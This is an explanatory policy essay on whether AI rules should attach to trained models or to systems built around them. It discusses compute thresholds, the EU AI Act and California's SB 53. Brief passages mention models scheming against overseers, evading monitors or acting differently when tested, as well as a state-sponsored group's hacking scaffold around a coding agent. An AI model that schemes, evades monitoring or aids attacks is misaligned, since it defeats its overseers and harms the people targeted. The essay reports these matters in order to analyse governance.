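# Should AI Rules Target Models or the Systems Built from Them?

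## Models, systems and the thresholds in AI rules

Governments and AI companies have written rules for the most capable AI, the kind that can write software, plan experiments and hold a conversation on almost any subject. These rules oblige companies to test for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans, guard their technology against theft and report serious incidents. Most drafters so far have applied the rules to the trained model. But people generally use a larger system that combines a model with instructions, tools and other software, and sometimes with other models. Such a system can do things that the model cannot do alone. Researchers, lawyers and officials therefore disagree about whether the rules should still target the model.

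### Models and systems

An AI model is a trained network. It consists of a set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture that determines how a computer combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. A language model takes text as input and produces the next fragment of text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The weights normally stay the same while people use the model. A model does nothing on its own; another program has to supply the input and do something with the output.

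An AI system is one or more models combined with other software to do a task. For example, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) classes GPT-4o as a model and ChatGPT running on GPT-4o as a system. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes nearly the same distinction. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission quotes the preamble, under which models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. On this reading, adding even a basic chat page to a model creates a system.

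The boundary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and many of the model definitions describe a model only by its place in a system. Two of their cases show why the boundary matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It put the fault with them rather than with the underlying model, because components they had added brought out the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy applied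 to the system, and any personal data that training had left in the model's weights remained there.

### What a scaffold adds

Take one model and one job, which is to find a security flaw in a program of fifty thousand lines and repair it.

The user pastes part of the program into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The chat software puts standing instructions before the question, adds the earlier conversation, and sends it all to the model, which produces an answer. The user has to choose which file to paste, try the repair, and come back with the error message.

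A coding agent leaves those chores to a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools, stores its notes and checks its work. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as opening a file, editing it, or running a command in a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The model outputs a request for one of those tools. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the output marks the job as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the scaffold also keeps a file of notes and feeds the relevant ones back in. It can also run the program's tests and return any failures to the model.

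Repeated attempts also help. If one attempt finds the flaw with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then *k* attempts find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at one in ten, twenty attempts succeed about 88% of the time. That figure is optimistic because copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so real attempts are not independent. The scaffold also needs a reliable way of recognising success, which is easy when a flaw crashes the program and hard when the product is, say, a legal argument. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help, which is one reason to think that the model still sets a limit.

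The model can also be used in a multi-agent system, in which several running copies of one model, or several different models, divide a task and exchange messages. For example, one copy coordinates the work by splitting the program into twenty parts and sending each part to another copy with its own terminal. Further copies try to reproduce every reported flaw and discard the false alarms.

The chat window, the coding agent and the team all use the same weights, but different parties may build them. The company that trained the model might run the chat window, a start-up that pays for access might build the coding agent, and one of the start-up's customers might assemble the team. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), it may never learn that the coding agent and the team exist.

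Google DeepMind has built something close to the coding agent in this example. Its Big Sleep joins a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use it to show that some systems extend the limit of what AI can do. They add that most systems, such as language-learning apps and customer-service bots, do not, and raise about the same safety concerns as the model they are built on. The argument over systems is mostly about the minority whose abilities depend noticeably on how someone combined the parts. These are called assembled systems here, whoever combined the parts.

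### Training compute and inference compute

In AI rules, compute is a count of arithmetic operations, usually in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Inference compute is the number used each time the trained model runs.

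The two figures that recur in legislation are 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. If a chip performed 10^15 operations a second, to use a round number, ten thousand of them at full speed would reach 10^25 operations in a little under twelve days and 10^26 in about 116. The lower figure covers models of the GPT-4 generation, and the higher one is roughly five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, by the estimate in the same article. Some models now exceed 10^26, but a model can be among the best with less. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations.

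There is no agreement on what the count should include. Published estimates often cover only the last big training run. The European figure also includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including a large "teacher" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one, and they treat building scaffolding as part of development. All of these methods count only what the developer did, and leave out anything a start-up or its customer later builds around the finished weights.

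Inference compute, by contrast, can be raised without retraining the model by anyone who can pay for it. A user can have the model work through a longer chain of reasoning, or run it many times and keep the best result. If the chat answer in the example takes one run of the model and the coding agent takes two hundred, a team of twenty such agents takes four thousand or more. Training compute is the same in all three cases. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but all the requests to a popular model can together use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training did.

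### Three kinds of trigger

Legislators and companies have used three sorts of fact to decide when the special duties for the most capable AI begin.

Training compute is the most common threshold. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its provider must then test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it afterwards. But it is a proxy for capabilities, and the Institute for Law and AI's article recommends using it only as a filter that prompts a closer look.

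Other duties depend on whether a model has a dangerous ability. A developer sets a capability threshold, such as a model being able to give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once its testers find that ability or cannot rule it out. The largest companies adopted such thresholds voluntarily. California's legislature has since made them compulsory for large developers through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full.

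The size of the developer can also matter, as in SB 53. The law's heavier duties apply to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. A very rich company that has not trained or begun to train such a model has no duties under this law. The dividing line is not final, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California's law works.

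The threshold of 10^26 operations is older than any of the state laws. President Biden introduced it in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, and it was the first compute threshold in force anywhere. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order contained two definitions. One covered models with dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce a chemical or biological weapon. The other applied the reporting duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, but the number remains in state law. California's legislature used it in a 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, and then in SB 53. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*,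 gives the same figure for New York. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and John Bailey compares the three states in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Trigger and object

Much of the disagreement over "model-level" rules comes from confusing a duty's trigger with its object. The trigger is the fact that makes the duty apply, and the object is what the duty requires someone to assess or control. For example, if a fire code requires owners of buildings above a certain height to rehearse evacuations, the height is the trigger and the evacuation plan is the object.

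A model and its developer's revenue trigger SB 53's duties, but those duties extend well beyond the model. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages risks from using its own models internally. The AI Act works similarly. According to the European Commission, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must consider the model's autonomy and its use in agents when managing risk. The rules therefore take some account of the coding agent in the example, even though the model triggers the duty.

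A "model-level rule" can mean a rule that a model triggers, or a rule that examines only the model. Goemans and colleagues use "model-level governance" for measures based on a model's profile of abilities, which leaves room for both. The complaint that such rules ignore systems has force against rules that examine only the model. A rule that a model triggers but that examines more than the model has a different fault, which is that it can miss a capable system whose model falls below the threshold. Suppose that training the model in the example took 3 × 10^25 operations and that its developer has trained nothing larger. The provider's duties apply in Europe, but the California law's duties for frontier developers do not, however capable the team of twenty is, because no one has crossed the threshold that would trigger them.

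### Four units and four disputes

AI rules could attach to four main things. One is the model, which puts the duties on whoever trained it. Another is the system, which would bring in the start-up behind the coding agent, at least if the agent can do markedly more than the model. Some writers prefer the developer as a whole, including all its models, products and internal uses. Others would monitor running compute and the traffic between agents, which would involve the cloud company whose machines the team of twenty uses. Goemans and colleagues treat monitoring compute and monitoring traffic as separate approaches, cloud governance and agent governance, but both concern AI while it is running. Few people defend only one of the four, but they disagree about which should be the main one.

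Their differences come down to four questions. The first is how much of what AI can do comes from outside the model, through scaffolds and extra inference compute. If a model working in a team of agents can do little more than the same model in a chat window, rules on the model will cover nearly everything that matters. The second is whether a developer's tests before release can show what other people's systems will later do with the model. The third is whether the laws as written already cover assembled systems because they regulate more than models, or whether such systems fail to meet the laws' triggers. The fourth is how many parties each approach would cover, given that a small number of companies train the most capable models and a very large number build on them.

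## The case for regulating by model

Defenders of model-level rules point out that few companies can afford to train one of the most capable models, while anyone with a subscription or a download can build on one. A regulator who watches large training runs therefore deals with a few rich companies, at the point where new abilities first appear. Regulating systems would mean finding, for example, the start-up behind a coding agent and then the start-up's customers, probably after they have put their systems to work.

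### Why count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest argument for using compute to identify the models that need attention. Its central premise is that compute tracks ability and risk. More training operations lower a model's loss (its error when predicting text it has not seen), and the relationship is regular enough that researchers have formulated it as "scaling laws". Lower loss tends to go with greater ability on practical tasks. Greater ability raises the risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things and will rely on it more heavily. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these relationships is loose and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

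The loose link between a model's loss and its abilities is a reason to watch the largest models. Loss falls smoothly with scale, but abilities can appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early models in GPT-3's development scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that scores jumped only at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but all-or-nothing success is often what matters, since a repair to a program either works or does not. If nobody can predict what the next increase in scale will bring, it makes sense to look hardest at the models that have just been scaled up.

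Compute is also a practical measure for regulators. Developers can estimate it in advance, so a duty to guard the weights can apply while training is still running. The cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. Training costs rise with compute. Assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for a leading chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. Most start-ups and universities spend far less than that.

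Evading a compute threshold is also unattractive. With a given design and training method, a developer who stays under the threshold by using fewer operations gets a weaker and less dangerous model. A developer could in principle hide a training run, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the 2024 debate over California's vetoed bill, argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when they had a good chance of getting caught.

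The case also depends on how much other people can improve a model afterwards. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that "post-training enhancements", such as further training and tools, can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They do not expect these enhancements to let a model skip several generations, and they note that some work better on larger models. On this view, the model roughly limits how capable both the start-up's coding agent and the team of twenty can be, so a regulator who knows that limit need not inspect every agent built on the model. They therefore want regulators to choose the threshold by looking at enhanced products such as ChatGPT, not raw models, and to consider a safety buffer of roughly tenfold for enhancements not yet invented.

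### Compute first, then tests

This argument doesn't require compute to measure danger precisely, because Heim and Koessler's proposed scheme uses compute only to decide which models to examine. The Institute for Law and AI's article takes the same position. In the earlier example, the developer's model needs 3 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold of 10^25, so the model would be examined.

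Before training, the developer estimates how many operations it will take and notifies the regulator that the model will cross the compute threshold. It also takes precautions that would be useless later, mainly protecting the weights from theft. Once the model is trained, testers try to bring out its full ability, using further training and other enhancements where these help, and compare the results with capability thresholds. If the model gives real help with, say, a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards to match. If not, the developer can drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. The developer repeats the tests periodically and for each new family of models, but not for minor variants.

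The stages come in this order because a rough measure should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, such as reporting and testing, while expensive and lasting ones should wait for a better measure. Other regulators, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, work this way. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level, and carries out a thorough risk assessment only if it has.

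Heim and Koessler think the European AI Act roughly fits their scheme. Under the Act, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can rebut this by showing that it does not. They would leave most AI rules out of the scheme. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems arise at any scale, so the rules for these problems should not depend on training compute.

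Testing every model directly would avoid the crude first stage, but Transformer objects to the expense. Regulators would have to order thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly lack the relevant abilities, and only the largest companies could easily afford them. Other first-stage measures, such as the number of users, track ability less well, and nobody can count users before release.

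### Objections to the count

Heim and Koessler answer one critic by name, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she misdescribes the thresholds' purpose. Biden's executive order and the AI Act used compute mainly to decide who must report and test, and a crude measure can do that. This is a good answer to the complaint about crudeness but a weaker one to the complaint about obsolescence, because a threshold that selects the wrong models is no use even for deciding who must report and test.

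Better algorithms are one reason a fixed line goes out of date. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites research that they contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months, or a sixteenfold gain over three years. The executive order set its line at 10^26 operations in October 2023. By October 2026, a developer would need only about 6 × 10^24 to match the results that 10^26 gave then, which is below even the European line. Heim and Koessler answer that this change is gradual, that no developer can speed it up just to escape a rule, and that regulators can lower the line as it happens. But cheaper chips and better algorithms also bring smaller firms within reach of any given line, so a regulator who keeps lowering it gradually loses the advantage of dealing with a few rich companies.

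The way algorithms improve partly answers this objection. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is typical, the developers who spend the most on compute keep much of the benefit, and the ranking of models by compute holds for longer. That is still no reason to keep the compute threshold fixed at one number.

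Distillation is a quicker way to stay under the compute threshold. A small model trained on the outputs of a large teacher model picks up much of the teacher's ability with far fewer operations. Defenders of the threshold can say that someone had to train the teacher, and that under the two-stage scheme testers have already examined it. That argument works for the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but less well when a different company owns the small model, because the teacher's developer cannot attach safeguards to it. The essay in Transformer expressly leaves aside how to deal with abilities that spread to smaller models. According to the Institute for Law and AI, early testing can give others time to prepare defences before the abilities spread.

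Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the developer rewards successful answers and so adjusts the weights. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the large first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because the scaling laws described only pretraining, later stages usually took only about 1% as many operations, and a full count would have to be redone each time somebody adapted the model. That 1% estimate predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning. If only pretraining counts today, a developer can stay under the threshold by moving operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning. An essay in Transformer, prompted by OpenAI's o1, suggested counting reinforcement learning as well, or extending the rules to models that match the abilities of those above the threshold, though it conceded that this is "a bit of a fudge".

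A regulator who accepts all these replies still has to decide which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to pretrain a small model, 4 × 10^24 to generate training text for it with a large model, and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. Two failed runs used another 4 × 10^24 in total, and training the large model took 2 × 10^26. The numbers are invented, but the ways of counting come from the law and the literature.

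| What the rule counts | Operations | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also synthetic text and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Also the failed runs | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Also the training of the large model | 2.16 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Heim and Koessler would use the top row. The AI Act's preamble supports the second, because it includes whatever a developer does before release to improve the model's abilities, though it is debatable whether a failed run does that. Casper and colleagues would include the teacher model. California's vetoed 2024 bill set a second threshold for fine-tuning and would have treated a model as new if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the details of measurement hardly mattered, because the compute in the largest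 runs was growing fourfold every year and would soon outweigh any differences in how it was counted. The details matter more for models near the threshold, which by 2026 included some of the best.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models, including some frontier ones, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably less. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), records McCandlish's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, so a rule that counted it would not put those models above 10^26.

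Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has outrun the growth in compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of his post, he also thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. But he argues that the total compute for one training run no longer indicates how capable the resulting model is.

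The disclosure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, guesses that the strongest, sold as Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26 operations. He adds that if a model of that strength once needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26. The threshold would then remain useful for the strongest models, though both figures are an outsider's estimates. The poster who began the thread worries about proposed international agreements that would police AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because a secret project would need a smaller cluster than the agreements' designers assumed.

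Kaplan disclosed the figure while arguing against limits based on pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published his company's pretraining loss in November and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on it and other measures, pausing at each until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. As evidence, he cites models with nearly the same loss but clearly different abilities, as measured by Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report the figures.

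| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within one company. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. By comparison, Anthropic's 2026 step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 added 4.7 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored lower than o1 and o3, so a limit set between its loss and theirs would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger ones. According to Kaplan, loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound.

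A compute threshold does not measure loss, but these comparisons of loss bear on it because, in Heim and Koessler's reasoning, more compute lowers loss and lower loss brings ability. The table weakens the case for the link from loss to ability, and the sub-10^26 disclosure weakens the case for the link from compute to loss. OpenAI's curve is further evidence about the link from compute to loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for the evaluation group METR that loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Under the usual scaling laws, compute that grows by a constant factor each year lowers loss by less each year. A sevenfold acceleration therefore points to an abrupt jump in compute or to better data and methods, and Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress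 makes better methods the likelier explanation.

### What survives

The two-stage scheme can correct the error of selecting a harmless model, but not the error of missing a dangerous one. When compute selects a harmless model, the tests clear it and the developer has lost some time and money. When it misses a dangerous one, nobody has to run the tests, so the second stage cannot correct the first. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence of this second kind of error. It also undercuts the factual premise of the 2024 defence, stated in Transformer, that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

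The problem is worst for a threshold of 10^26 operations. A lower threshold would catch more of these models, and Anthropic itself has asked for 10^25 for large developers, but repeatedly lowering it would also catch many ordinary models. California's law partly avoids the problem because it covers a developer once any one of its models exceeds the threshold. It would still miss a company that followed Kaplan's forecast and never exceeded 10^26 in a single run.

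This criticism barely affects capability thresholds. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, testers examine the finished model, after reinforcement learning, and the result does not depend on how many operations were used to train it. If anything, the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 strengthens the case for such tests, because they detect the improvement that loss does not measure. Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds an ability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, where they could test models that the public never sees.

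An ability score does not exist until training has finished, so developers cannot use it to decide whether to secure the weights beforehand. They can measure loss earlier, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning begins. Loss gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a low loss is a good reason to examine the model more closely, but a high loss does not make it safe to be less careful.

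Some measures may be easier for a developer to falsify than others. Kaplan points out, in 机器之心's account, that a laboratory can easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers don't choose a model for its loss. Making an ability score look worse means making the product worse or lying to auditors. Heim and Koessler, however, worried in 2024 that a developer could adjust a benchmark score to escape regulation without making the model much less capable. They and Kaplan can both be right, because commercial pressure protects some scores more than others. Customers compare scores for writing software, so a developer has a reason not to lower them. That pressure is much weaker for a score that measures help with a biological weapon, which no honest customer wants to see rise.

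A badly designed trigger can also change how developers train. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he suspects is less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, four models that went through the later stages of training together scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest base model to the largest. He calls this preliminary, since the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. A reporting threshold that counts only pretraining compute would push developers in the same direction, though much less strongly than a limit.

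### A poor proxy and the wrong unit

All of this evidence supports the claim that compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do. It is not evidence that the model is the wrong thing to regulate, though critics of model-level rules sometimes treat it that way.

Suppose legislators could replace compute with an easy, exact measure of any model's ability, available before training. Efficient algorithms, distillation and the Claude models below 10^26 operations would no longer be problems, because in each case compute is a misleading guide to ability. The rules would still apply to models and would work better. But regulators would be no more certain whether the start-up's coding agent can do things that its model cannot.

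The argument fails in the other direction as well. Compute could track the ability of models perfectly and the model might still be the wrong unit to regulate, because scaffolds could add so much that two systems built on the same model posed quite different dangers. To conclude that the model is the wrong unit because compute is a poor proxy, a critic would also have to show, with evidence other than figures on training compute, either that even a good measure of the model would give a poor idea of what people can do with it, or that the company that trained the model cannot control the danger.

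Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, but it changes the weights and so produces a new model rather than an addition to the old one. Under a model-level rule, o3 is therefore a different model from GPT-4o, and a tester who examines o3 will see the difference.

Models like o1 and o3 work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of the rise from 127 to 149 probably comes from using more inference compute on each question. A single score does not separate that gain from the gain due to new weights. The tester also has to decide how long to let the model run, and a customer with more money may later let it run longer. This gives some support to critics of regulating by model, but how much depends on the size of the gains available outside the model. Heim and Koessler's case for the model rests on their 2024 expectation that such gains would stay too small to lift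 a model past others trained with ten or a hundred times the compute.

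## The case for assessing the assembled system

Goemans and colleagues think that the gains available outside the model are now too large to leave out of the rules. Nine of the eleven people who wrote their June 2026 position paper work at Google DeepMind, and the other two work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They expect model-level rules to stay important for years, but they object to relying on those rules alone, because a developer's tests before release are a good guide to danger only while most of what AI can do comes from the training run. Google DeepMind has a stake in this argument, since other firms would take on some of the work of managing risk, though it would also have duties for the systems it builds itself, such as Big Sleep.

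### Gains from outside the model

The paper's central idea is the non-model gain, an improvement in ability that comes from neither pretraining nor the standard training that follows it. Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds that already matter.

Inference gain comes from using more compute at inference, which did little for early language models. It became important in late 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, because reinforcement learning had made models better at using the extra compute. A small model can now match a larger one, within limits, if someone pays to run it for longer. Goemans and colleagues worry mainly that this could shrink the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. Safeguards on a closed model achieve little if an attacker can get the same ability by running a downloaded model for longer.

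Systems gain comes from additions made after standard training, such as tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this category does not exactly follow the line between model and software. It covers what somebody does to one model for one job, as opposed to what a developer routinely does to every model. These gains cost little compared with pretraining. Once somebody publishes the design of a good scaffold, anyone can copy it, whereas the weights of a closed model stay with their owner. Goemans and colleagues also think that elaborate systems gain more from a better model, although simple tools add less as models improve. One of their examples is the scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the autumn of 2025.

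Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers lack, such as classified data on software flaws or dangerous pathogens, a government's weapons expertise, or restricted hardware. Few people hold such assets, so few can produce the gain, but the developer cannot measure it without access to them. Governments hold most of these assets, and a rule addressed to companies would do little about how governments use them.

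One product often combines more than one kind of gain. For example, tools can enable a hacking agent to understand flaws, and compute can enable it to test many possible attacks.

Three further gains may matter later. Embodiment gain arises when a model controls a machine, so that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) can lead to physical damage as well as bad text. Continual learning would let the weights keep changing during use. Today's models mostly do not do this, because learning a new task tends to make them worse at old ones. If they did, the model in use would no longer be the one that was tested, and it might have lost its safety training by accident or because a malicious user fed it bad data. Diffusion effects come from many copies or agents running at once, as when a dominant model spreads a subtle flaw wherever it is used or trading agents set off a chain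 reaction in a market. Assessing a single assembled system would miss diffusion effects, as would assessing only the model.

### How model-level governance fails

Goemans and colleagues give three conditions under which model-level governance gets worse. Elicitation failure means developers have more trouble bringing out the abilities others will get from their model. Mitigation failure means they find a dangerous ability but have more trouble containing it. Overhang cost is the expected harm from an ability that testers failed to bring out, and it can rise even if they test as well as before.

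Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose testers miss a dangerous ability in one model out of twenty, and each miss causes 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.5 units per model. If new scaffolds make testing harder and testers now miss one in ten, the expected harm doubles to 1. If they still miss one in twenty, but stronger models make each miss cause 40 units of harm, the expected harm rises to 2. Better testing would help in both cases, but it would not help a developer that knows about the ability and cannot stop people from using it, perhaps because the weights are public. Goemans and colleagues concentrate on elicitation, so most of their argument concerns what testers can find out.

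### Safety as a property of use

An older argument for looking beyond the model comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether an AI is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email might warn the reader of an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link. The same email would be harmless if the link were harmless. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer can stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, because most of what an attacker would ask about is ordinary biology.

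Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mainly to misuse, and allow exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally made an exception for intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew it because a model has no way to determine whether the person in the picture agreed. A developer can still have the model refuse all nudity, and many do, because users lose much less than they would if it refused to write any email. So whether to act on the model or elsewhere depends partly on how much legitimate use a refusal would prevent.

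Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on models useless. A later position paper, *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), sorts the available controls into three layers: the training data, the weights, and the inputs, outputs and actions of the deployed system. The paper recommends combining the layers because controls at each one have typical failures when used alone.

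Safety engineers in other industries have long assessed systems in use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess against particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. It classes most work on frontier models as upstream safety, which deals with dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb. The downstream method needs a description of the conditions of use, which a general-purpose model lacks. The coding agent in the earlier example comes much closer to having one, because the start-up knows which tools the agent has and what customers use it for.

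Only part of this older argument supports regulating system builders. Narayanan and Kapoor's phisher may gain no new ability from his software, and an assessor would find that it writes emails competently. The defences they prefer, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, work at the point of attack, outside the attacker's system. Goemans and colleagues are concerned with systems that can do things their models cannot. Duties on builders address that concern but would do little about phishing.

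Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this kind of testing because model developers are better off not knowing the results. A developer that builds the strongest possible hacking tool around its own model may learn that the model is good for hacking and that the developer cannot prevent this. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model.

Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that an AI is safe enough for a stated purpose. The safety case argued that the model could not scheme, meaning work covertly against its overseers, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this argument mostly covers a base model with human oversight. In realistic use inside a company, the model runs within a larger set of agent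 software, and the combination might produce the abilities needed for scheming. The review does not show that this has happened.

### Which builders, and what they would owe

The system governance that Goemans and colleagues propose would not affect most builders. They doubt that it is feasible or useful to make providers of ordinary apps follow frontier safety practices beyond what existing law requires. Their proposal concerns builders whose systems are much more capable than the base model, as a third party's coding assistant or general-purpose agent might be. These builders are best placed to take at least some responsibility because they know how the parts of their systems fit together.

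Such builders would test their systems for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, much as model developers do now. Goemans and colleagues prioritise systems optimised for coding, cybersecurity and machine learning research. They also note that product liability, consumer protection and data protection laws often place some responsibility on these firms already.

The start-up in the earlier example would probably have these duties if its coding agent were markedly better than the model in a chat window. The customer that assembles the team of twenty agents is a harder case. Its team may be the most capable of the three systems, but Goemans and colleagues write about system providers, and the customer only uses the team internally. Duties that applied only to sellers would not cover this customer. If the duties also covered internal use, a regulator would have to find out that the team existed.

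Model developers would keep their present duties and would test their models with standard scaffolds and extra inference compute. They would also have to publish detailed model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, tests and limits) and explain to builders what their tests were for and what they left out. The start-up would want to know which tools the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and which dangers they never examined. If they allowed five attempts at each task and the start-up's agent makes two hundred, the start-up would know that the developer's results do not cover its product. But instructions detailed enough for an honest builder to repeat a test for hacking ability would also help a dishonest one, so the developer would have to share some of them privately.

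Goemans and colleagues would also have developers test what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, because finding the most it could ever do is becoming unrealistic. After release, developers would watch code-sharing sites and public rankings of agents for new techniques, and test again when one appeared.

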